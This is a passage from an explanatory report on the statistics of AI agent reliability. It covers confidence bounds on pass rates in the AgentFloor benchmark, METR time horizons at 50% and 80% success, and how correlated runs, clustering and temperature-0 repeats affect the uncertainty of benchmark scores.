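With an 80% target, no model earns credit on B or C, but the verdicts differ. All 16 models are below the target on C, while seven are undetermined on B. Three of those seven scored 72% and have upper bounds that round to 80%, so a slightly different interval method would place them below the target. The other four scored between 76% and 84% and are more clearly undetermined.

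Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B scored highest on tier B. Each passed 105 of 125 runs, or 84%, with an interval from 78% to 90%. To be credited with 80% reliability, each needed 108 or 109 passes, depending on the interval method. A model with a true success rate of 85% would probably have missed that mark, as the earlier power calculation for 125 runs showed. With a uniform prior and independent runs, 105 passes give a probability of about 85% that the true success rate exceeds 80%. That is somewhat optimistic because these two models were chosen for scoring highest of 16, but it would still be wrong to conclude that no open-weight model in the test is 80% reliable on tier B.

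With a 90% target, the same two models are borderline. Their bootstrap upper bounds round to 90%, while the exact upper bound for 105 passes in 125 runs is just below 90%.

On tier C, Gemma 4 26B scored 59% (interval 50% to 68%) and Ministral 3 8B scored 56% (interval 47% to 65%). Both intervals include 60%, so both models are undetermined at that target. The data show that all 16 models fall short of 70% on C, but not that all 16 fall short of 60%. On D and E, the highest upper bounds are 44% and 22%, so all 16 models fall short of both targets.

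GPT-5 does not earn credit at 80% on tier B either, because the interval around its score of 82% runs from 71% to 93%. This interval is wider than those of the open-weight models because GPT-5 had fewer runs. On tier C, its interval runs from 36% to 67%, so its result against the 60% target is also undetermined.

### A break across tiers is not a break across model sizes

The break between B and C is between tiers of tasks, so it doesn't show how reliability changes with model size within any one tier. AgentFloor shows that when one model reaches the target, it is often false that every larger model does too, although the phrase "smallest credited model" can suggest this.

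Qwen3.5 2B is the smallest model credited with reaching 70% on tier B. Of the 12 larger models, two earn credit, six are undetermined, and four are below 70%, including Mistral Small 3.2 24B, which scored 16%. In all ten cases where the table lists a smallest credited model, the intervals put at least one larger model below the target.

The Ministral 3 family has one of the largest reversals. On tier B, its 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models scored 56%, 84% and 28%. The 14-billion model did worse than the 8-billion one on every tier, and on single tool calls it scored 24% while the 8-billion model scored 84%. Karmakar and Chatterjee could not fully explain this result. For Mistral Small, which fell from 93% on tier A to 16% on tier B, they suspect that its format for tool calls was incompatible with their test program. If so, connecting the model to the tools differently might raise its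 score.

Settings can also change how model sizes rank. On tier B, Qwen3 scored 64% at 8 billion parameters, 84% at 14 billion and 72% at 32 billion. When Karmakar and Chatterjee switched off the models' reasoning mode, the 8-billion and 14-billion models lost 9 and 12 points, and the 32-billion model gained 12. Applying these changes to the scores above gives 55%, 72% and 84%, so scores would rise with size. The smallest Qwen3 model to earn credit at 70% would then probably have 32 billion parameters instead of 14 billion.

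On tier A, Qwen3 improves steadily with size even in its default mode. Its five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, score 44%, 69%, 76%, 92% and 96%. The smallest Qwen3 model credited with reaching the target has 1.7 billion parameters when the target is 60%, 14 billion when it is 70% or 80%, and 32 billion when it is 90%. Between the smallest and largest models, the log-odds of success rise by an average of about 0.6 per doubling of size, which is close to the gradual family described earlier and far from a jump. So one family can improve gradually with size on a tier while most models do much worse on the next tier up.

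Model size was an unreliable guide to success on another benchmark too. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), which tests tool calling in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, reports success rates from 0% to 79% among models with about 1.4 billion. A Qwen model with only 0.5 billion reached 72%, but its rate fell by 40 points when its answers were sampled at random. These differences partly reflect training and prompt format, whose effects the comparison could not separate from the effect of size.

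*APTBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions, reports a clear gap between Qwen3 1.7B and the 4-, 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions, and concludes that agent abilities require a minimum size. But a gap between two sizes in one family does not establish a minimum for other families. Qwen3.5 2B scored 80% on AgentFloor's tier B, higher than most of the larger models. The two benchmarks test different things, so their results do not contradict each other, but the Qwen3.5 2B score is a reason to doubt a general threshold.

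*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper break. In its 33 tasks, an agent must pass on items such as signed links and login tokens unchanged and before they expire. Qwen 3.5 passed none of 99 runs at 4 billion parameters but 56.6% at 9 billion. The Wilson interval for the larger model starts at 47%, so the switch from missing the target to meeting it falls between these two sizes for every target from about 5% to 45%. Even if the smaller model's true success rate were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with 99 failures, the log-odds would still have to rise by nearly 3 per doubling of parameters.

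This break does not extend to higher targets. At 60%, the result for the 9-billion-parameter model is undetermined, while the 397-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% with a lower bound of 61%, so it counts as reaching the target. At 80%, the larger model falls below the target. Performance therefore rises steeply with size at first and then levels off, and the size at which the family seems to acquire the ability depends on the target.

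Scores on these tasks also varied widely among models of similar size. Wang and colleagues treat successive versions of GPT-5 as having nearly the same number of parameters, yet the observed rate rose from 23% to 71%, fell to 49% and then rose to 75%. They suggest that further training for agent work can make models worse at these tasks.

Wang and colleagues also state that none of their 38 models clears 80%, based on observed pass rates. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 77 of 99 runs, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 85%. Because this interval includes 80%, the model is undetermined at that target, like the best models on AgentFloor's tier B.

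### The smallest model that answers consistently

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a related measure in *STEM*, the Transition Index, which is the smallest model in a family that, along with every larger model, answers a given question correctly. They tested eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on six benchmarks and recorded whether each model answered each question correctly. If the three smallest models are wrong and the other five are right, the index is the fourth-smallest model.

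Unlike the lower-bound rule, this definition guarantees that every larger model tested also succeeds, because it excludes every question on which a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds. Hu and colleagues call such questions abnormal and suspect that the smaller model had memorised the answer. They discard 13% of the questions in the maths test GSM8K and 66% of those in the science test GPQA.

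The index has no confidence interval because each model has a single result per question, and chance could produce many of the reversals. Suppose eight models have success probabilities on a question that rise evenly with model size from 20% to 90%, and their results are independent. The chance that the results switch only once, from wrong to right, or are all right or all wrong, is 21%. The rule would discard the question 79% of the time, even though no model had memorised anything and larger models were better.

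The results on GPQA fit this explanation. The questions are multiple choice, and the eight models scored only 31% to 45%, so many of their correct answers were probably guesses. Guessing may not explain everything, because Hu and colleagues also discard 42% of the problems in MATH, where a guess is rarely right. Repeating each question several times would help distinguish guessing from memorisation.

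The filtering matters less for their purpose of placing a new model within the Qwen3 range using few questions. They placed two outside models in the correct size range in all 100 trials. But an evaluator looking for the smallest reliable model should keep the reversals. By the same standard, tiers A0, A and B of AgentFloor would be abnormal at every target where a model earns credit, and discarding them would remove the most useful information in the results for a user choosing between the Ministral models.

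### Targets that the data cannot test

A range of targets can also extend beyond what the data can support. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) shows one way to report this. Cao studied software that monitors the first steps of a coding agent and stops the run once its confidence that the agent will succeed or fail is high enough. Cao found two cases in which this confidence was too high, then checked whether the errors remained when the required confidence changed from 95% to 90%, 92.5% or 97.5%.

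For predictions that GPT-5-mini would succeed, the error remained at all four levels. For predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, it remained at the first three, where the software's confidence was 11 to 14 points too high. At the fourth level, 97.5%, none of the eight data splits had the required minimum of 20 predictions. Cao recorded that level as "not evaluable" instead of estimating a value, and reported that the error persisted at three out of three evaluable levels. Cao states that the missing result is not evidence that the error disappears.

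A reliability target is evaluable only if there are enough runs for a perfect score to earn credit. For example, Islam and colleagues' 95% target for logic puzzles was not evaluable with 20 runs per setting. In AgentFloor, 125 flawless runs give an exact two-sided 95% lower bound of 97.1%, so all four targets are evaluable for the open-weight models. GPT-5's 45 runs could give a lower bound of at most 92.1%, which is enough for the 90% target but not for the 95% target.

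Gemma 4 26B passed all 125 runs on A0, so its published bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. Anyone who used these intervals to extend the table to a 99% target would conclude that the model meets it, even though 125 runs are too few to show 99% reliability, even with no failures.

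## What changes when a trend is measured at 80% success instead of 50%?

AgentFloor's tiers have no common scale of difficulty, but METR measures each task's difficulty by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR can therefore express a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, and track how fast the horizon grows from one model to the next. In METR's original data, raising the target from 50% to 80% made the horizons much shorter but hardly changed their growth rate.

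### From test results to a time horizon

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's current collection of 228 tasks. They range from choices that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script in a list of files, to software projects that take a professional more than 20 hours. METR times people on most tasks and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. The horizon therefore measures human labour, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against reading it as the time an AI can work alone.

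Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), rearranged slightly, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon T<sub>s</sub> for a required success rate s, METR solves p(t) = s:

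$$T_s = h\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β. If β is 2, the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon. If β is 1, it is a quarter, and if β is 0.6, it is about a tenth. METR reads both horizons off the same curve and does no separate testing for the 80% horizon.

### Doubling times of 212 and 213 days

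Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. They found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. They repeated the analysis at 80% to check whether the choice of target mattered, and got a doubling time of 213 days. The horizons were much shorter at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 15 minutes, compared with 59 minutes at 50%.

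The target therefore matters little for measuring how fast models are improving, but a lot for deciding which tasks to give them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, converts the gap into a delay. A factor of four is two doublings, so at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured, models would reach 80% success on the tasks they now complete 50% of the time in about 14 months.

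The doubling times match closely partly because of the method. If every model had the same slope β, each model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the doubling times would be equal. Kwa and colleagues gave each model its own slope, so their check shows that the slopes had not drifted much over those six years. METR later found that a version with one slope for all models, which gives the same doubling time at any success target, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the others it tried.

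### If models fail at a constant rate

Ord proposes a simple explanation for the gap between the horizons: errors compound over the steps of a task, as in the 30-step example earlier. With accuracy p per step, the chance of completing H steps is p<sup>H</sup>. Setting this equal to the required success rate s gives the horizon in steps:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

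Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula. With 99% accuracy per step, the horizon is 69 steps at 50% success and 22 at 80%. The accuracy cancels out of the ratio:

$$\frac{H_{80}}{H_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every AI model, because three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a 51% chance of all succeeding. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Ord's model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time, since halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the horizon at every target. It predicts a 90% horizon of about one seventh of the 50% horizon and a 99% horizon of about one seventieth.

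Ord drew constant-failure curves over the published results for six models and judged that they fit about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared the fits by eye and calls for a formal test.

A ratio below a third is also what one would expect if failure rates are constant within each task but differ between tasks, a possibility that Ord raises. Suppose the failure rate per minute varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging over all the tasks of length t gives a success rate of

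$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\, h e^{-hr}\, dr = \frac{1}{1 + t/h},$$

which is METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as measured. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore doesn't tell us whether Ord's explanation or METR's curve is better, because both could be right.

Sinha and colleagues found more direct evidence against a constant failure rate. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, so the models' own mistakes seem to make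 later mistakes more likely.

If the failure rate rises during a task, failures come late, which moves the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon and raises the ratio. Differences between tasks lower it. A measured ratio near a third could come from a constant failure rate or from these two effects cancelling out. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering, so a constant rate may describe those models better.

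### The longest horizons in 2026

The 80% horizon seems to be a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon for more recent models. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. An adjusted 80% figure in the same analysis implies an original value of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Compared with the 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold.

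This could mean that reliability is lagging behind, but the comparison is weak because the two models were tested on different versions of the task collection and the slope for Opus 4.6 is hard to estimate. With a single slope for all models, METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, about a fifth as long.

METR has few tasks long enough to test such models. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but only to 31, and METR has measured how long humans take for just five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few long machine-learning tasks whose descriptions are public, and leaving out all the public tasks cuts its 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the collection as nearly saturated.

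In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The released model may have a longer horizon, because Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March analysis, says the early version seems notably less capable than the one launched in April.

For models this strong, the 80% horizon has the advantage of falling among shorter tasks, which are more plentiful. To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR is running out of them.

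### Why high targets depend more on the assumed curve

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 depends more on the choice of curve than its 50% horizon does. METR fitted about a dozen alternative curves, and the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Compared with the standard curve, reasonable alternatives raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

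The cause is that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalises each failure in proportion to the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as one at 50%. Minimising these penalties makes the fitted slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raises the 50% horizon.

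METR showed that better results on short tasks can raise a model's 80% horizon while lowering its 50% horizon. When it changed every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

An earlier error in METR's method had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered every model's 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting the error reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

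Errors in the human times also affect the two horizons differently. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. If a guess is much too low, a long, hard task is counted as a short one, and the model's failures on it lower the 80% horizon. Among the longest tasks, the estimated lengths are more likely to be too high, which inflates the best models' 50% horizons. METR's rough correction for both effects changes Opus 4.6's horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, though METR stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

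At success targets above 80%, the estimated horizon depends more on the assumed curve than on the data. The table compares three kinds of curve that METR tried, each adjusted here to give a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull (failure rate changes steadily with task length) | 6.0 minutes | 20 seconds |
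| Cauchy (allows more failures on easy tasks) | 2.7 minutes | under a nanosecond |

Under the Cauchy curve, the model effectively never reaches 99%, however short the task. The three curves agree exactly at 50% and 80%, so only a large number of runs on very short tasks could show which curve is right. METR expects horizons at higher targets to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. The doubling time may be similar, but that does not tell a user the length of task the model can complete with 99% reliability.

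### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

The 80% horizon also depends on what "80% success on one-hour tasks" means. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, describes two readings. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

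The typical and marginal horizons are equal at 50% success, because unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out. They differ at 80%, because an easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. Moss estimates that tasks of equal length vary so much that one standard deviation of extra difficulty has the same effect as making a task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he gets a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's estimate of 15 minutes falls between them.

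The marginal horizon is the natural counterpart of a success rate defined over a population of tasks. Moss argues that it is also the horizon that matters in practice, and Barry agrees, but they disagree about its size. Moss first described METR's figure as a typical horizon. Kwa replied that it is closer to the marginal one, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, both hard and easy. Moss then withdrew his description but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition. Barry's statistical model gives marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects that Moss's marginal horizons are so short because Moss counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

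The choice of definition affects forecasts much less. In one of Moss's scenarios, where progress speeds up, switching from the typical to the marginal horizon delays a distant milestone by only about 0.9 years, because both horizons grow at the same rate.

### A curve that bends

All of METR's logistic fits assume that doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from five hours to ten. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption.

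They define a horizon for any required success rate q. Let p<sub>j</sub>(t) be model j's average success rate on tasks that take a human time t. The q-horizon is the task length at which this average equals q:

$$\text{th}_q(j) = p_j^{-1}(q).$$

This is a marginal horizon in Moss's sense. The definition requires success to fall as tasks get longer, but it does not require a logistic curve. In the simpler of their two main models, Nguyen and Fithian estimate p<sub>j</sub> with

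$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where α<sub>j</sub> is the ability of model j and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and it can bend but never slope downwards. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each model, without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian use one f for all 26 models, so every model's results help to determine its shape. Their second version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for the tendency of repeated runs of a task to agree.

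The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's collection, a task that takes a human half an hour is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes, so a slight improvement can raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

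A flat stretch in the success curve also affects the 50% and 80% horizons at different times. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.7 per doubling of task length, but by only 0.1 per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. These slopes are invented for illustration, and the real curve bends more gently.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gain in ability from the row above (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 32 seconds | |
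| 30 minutes | 45 seconds | 0.33 |
| 5 hours | 76 minutes | 2.33 |

In the first step, the 50% horizon grows tenfold while the 80% horizon barely changes. In the second, the 50% horizon grows tenfold again and the 80% horizon grows a hundredfold. Evaluators tracking different targets would see a sudden leap at different times, but neither leap would mean that ability had suddenly improved. Over a long enough period, the two horizons could still have similar doubling times.

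Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicting the results in each group from the other four. They used two general measures of accuracy and two scores that evaluate horizons directly, one at 80% and one at 50%. The 80% score adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the model's horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. The 50% score is similar. Both versions of their curves did better than the logistic curve with a shared slope on all four measures under each of three ways of weighting the tasks, so the improvement applies to 80% horizons as well as 50% horizons.

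Most of the improvement comes from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' revised 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis does little to reduce uncertainty about the horizons of current models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own revised horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

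When a new model's horizon jumps, Nguyen and Fithian suggest also checking its success rates on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and 1 hour. If those rates have hardly changed, the jump mostly reflects a flat stretch in the curve. They estimate that this is true of the step from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's set of tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond that length.

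## What uncertainty does the lower bound leave out?

Most lower bounds on a pass rate leave out the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the test. They are calculated as if every run were independent, and as if the evaluator chose the target beforehand, tested one model, and looked at the results once. METR's intervals for its time horizons do include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because METR resamples whole tasks to get them.

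### Nine failed runs or one failed task

GPT-5 passed 36 of 45 runs on AgentFloor's tier A0, and all nine failures came from one of the five tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee report an interval of 67% to 91% around the 80% score.

This interval is too wide for a user who will give GPT-5 the same five tasks again, because the results did not vary within any task and a second test would probably also score close to 80%. But the nine runs per task add no information about other tasks, so the interval is much too narrow for a user with new tasks of the same kind. GPT-5 passed four of the five tasks, which gives that user an exact one-sided 95% lower bound of 34%.

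Even a perfect score on five tasks is weak evidence about new ones. Gemma 4 26B passed all 125 of its runs on A0, and the lower bound for passing five tasks out of five is 0.05<sup>1/5</sup> = 55%. With five tasks per tier, no model's lower bound for new tasks can reach 60%. By the same arithmetic as for runs, an 80% target would need at least 14 tasks, all passed. These bounds also assume that the tasks are a random sample, although Karmakar and Chatterjee designed them to fit the tiers.

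The width of the published interval depends on what the bootstrap resamples. Karmakar and Chatterjee write that their bootstrap draws combinations of a wording and a repeat. GPT-5 had nine such combinations on A0. Each covered all five tasks and contained four passes and one failure, so drawing whole combinations would give 80% every time, and the interval would have no width. Drawing the 45 runs one by one gives 67% to 91%, so their software probably did this instead.

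Any interval also misses a scoring error that recurs in every run. Karmakar and Chatterjee attribute the failed keyword check to GPT-5 because Gemma passed it. If the check was wrong, GPT-5 passed all five tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this kind of analysis does not detect systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, because the bias adds no variation.

### What correlated runs are worth

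Most results lie between the extremes of independent runs and identical ones. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. With n runs in total and m runs per task, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

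For GPT-5 on A0, ρ is 1 and m is 9, so 45 runs are worth 45/9 = 5.

The two best open-weight models on tier B passed 84% of 125 runs, 25 on each of five tasks. The table shows how the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for that score depends on ρ.

| ρ | Effective runs | Normal approximation | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 78% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 72% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 66% | 59% |
| 1 | 5 | 52% | 41% |

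If ρ were 0.3, neither model would still be credited with meeting a 70% target. These figures are rough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the formula approximates a variance, so using the effective sample size in a binomial calculation is only a first-order approximation.

The same work gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled answers. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt, and it isn't enough to calculate how often a single answer would be harmful, which is what matters to users.

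Measured values of ρ vary too widely for guessing to be safe. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91, which makes the whole benchmark equivalent to about 130 independent questions. For a model scoring 75%, accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that accounting for correlation within prompts made almost no difference to data from Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. Arena users seldom submit the same prompt, so most groups contain a single vote.

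The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit. Treating each answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one of its measurements more than a hundredfold. Under this rule, AgentFloor has five units per tier. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to group results depends on how the sample was drawn, not on correlation alone. A user who cares only about AgentFloor's five tasks doesn't need to group by task, because those tasks aren't a sample from a larger set.

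### Why five clusters are too few

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up how far its results lie above or below the overall average. If these totals are D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>k</sub> for k clusters, with n results in all, the standard error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_k^2}.$$

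If most results in a cluster lie on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up and the clustered standard error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the differences tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

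*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random shift in score, produces the same correction as Miller's formula if results are equally correlated within every cluster. Miller's formula is safer when some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, because it doesn't assume a common correlation. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters with replacement instead of single results.

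Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both work poorly with only five clusters. For GPT-5 on A0, clustering raises the standard error from 6 to 18 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 45% to an impossible 115%. A cluster bootstrap resamples the five tasks, of which GPT-5 passed four, and gives an interval of 40% to 100%. The exact two-sided lower bound for four tasks out of five is 28%, well below the lower end of either interval. For a model that passed all five tasks, both methods would give an interval of zero width. A handful of tasks gives a poor estimate of how much tasks vary, and resampling cannot produce a kind of task that was never in the test. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from the econometricians Cameron and Miller that these methods need about 50 clusters.

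In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the shortfall on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the full pool.

| Templates | Problems per template | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
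|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The cluster bootstrap interval covered the score on the full benchmark 82% of the time when the tasks came from four code repositories, 53% with two and never with one. The bootstrap failed because it had too few repositories to resample, even though tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated (ρ around 0.04, compared with 0.74 for maths problems from the same template).

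Because ρ cannot be estimated from a small test alone, Qiu takes its value from other data and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten templates with ten problems each, this raises the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 points by which scores actually varied. With this correction, coverage was between 93% and 98% on the concentrated maths tests and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, public results from three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage fell to 76% with ten templates.

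An evaluator could try something similar with AgentFloor, because Karmakar and Chatterjee have released all their runs. Pooling the differences between tasks across all six tiers would give a better estimate of ρ than five tasks can. The estimate would still be approximate, since Qiu found that ρ varies between models on the same benchmark.

Adding runs per task reduces uncertainty much less than adding tasks does. With ρ at 0.74, doubling the problems per template from five to ten reduces the standard error by only about 2%.

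### Repeating a prompt at temperature 0

For the open-weight models, AgentFloor's 125 runs per tier are 25 prompts repeated five times at temperature 0. If a model always gave the same result on the same prompt, its score would be a multiple of 4%. Karmakar and Chatterjee list 79 tier scores above zero for these models, and 68 are multiples of 4%, compared with the roughly one in five expected if repeats varied independently. Most repeats therefore seem to duplicate earlier results, so 105 passes in 125 runs are closer to the evidence from 21 passes in 25. Counting them that way lowers the exact one-sided bound from 78% to 67%, and this still doesn't account for having only five tasks.

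Repeats at temperature 0 are still useful for checking whether results are stable, because models are not fully deterministic even then. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%. The likely cause is that graphics processors do not always do arithmetic in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can change a word.

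Responses with different wording are often judged the same way. Larsen had a judge model label each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, the label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, the label changed for 81 requests, and the judge caused at least nine of those changes by giving different labels to five identical responses.

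For Llama, a single run agreed with the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate agreement, because the majority includes the run being compared. They suggest that at temperature 0, running the same prompt a second time adds much less information than running a new one. The data come from refusals by fairly small models, and results may be less stable for agents, which can go wrong at any step.

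Miller separates the two sources of variation. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where Var(x) measures how much the chance of success differs between questions and E[σ²] is the average variance of repeated answers to one question. Repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of true/false questions. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

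At temperature 0, the same model either always passes or always fails each question. Var(x) rises to 1/4 and E[σ²] drops to zero, so repeating questions no longer reduces the variance. Lowering the temperature has tripled the variance that remains after unlimited repeats, so Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise.

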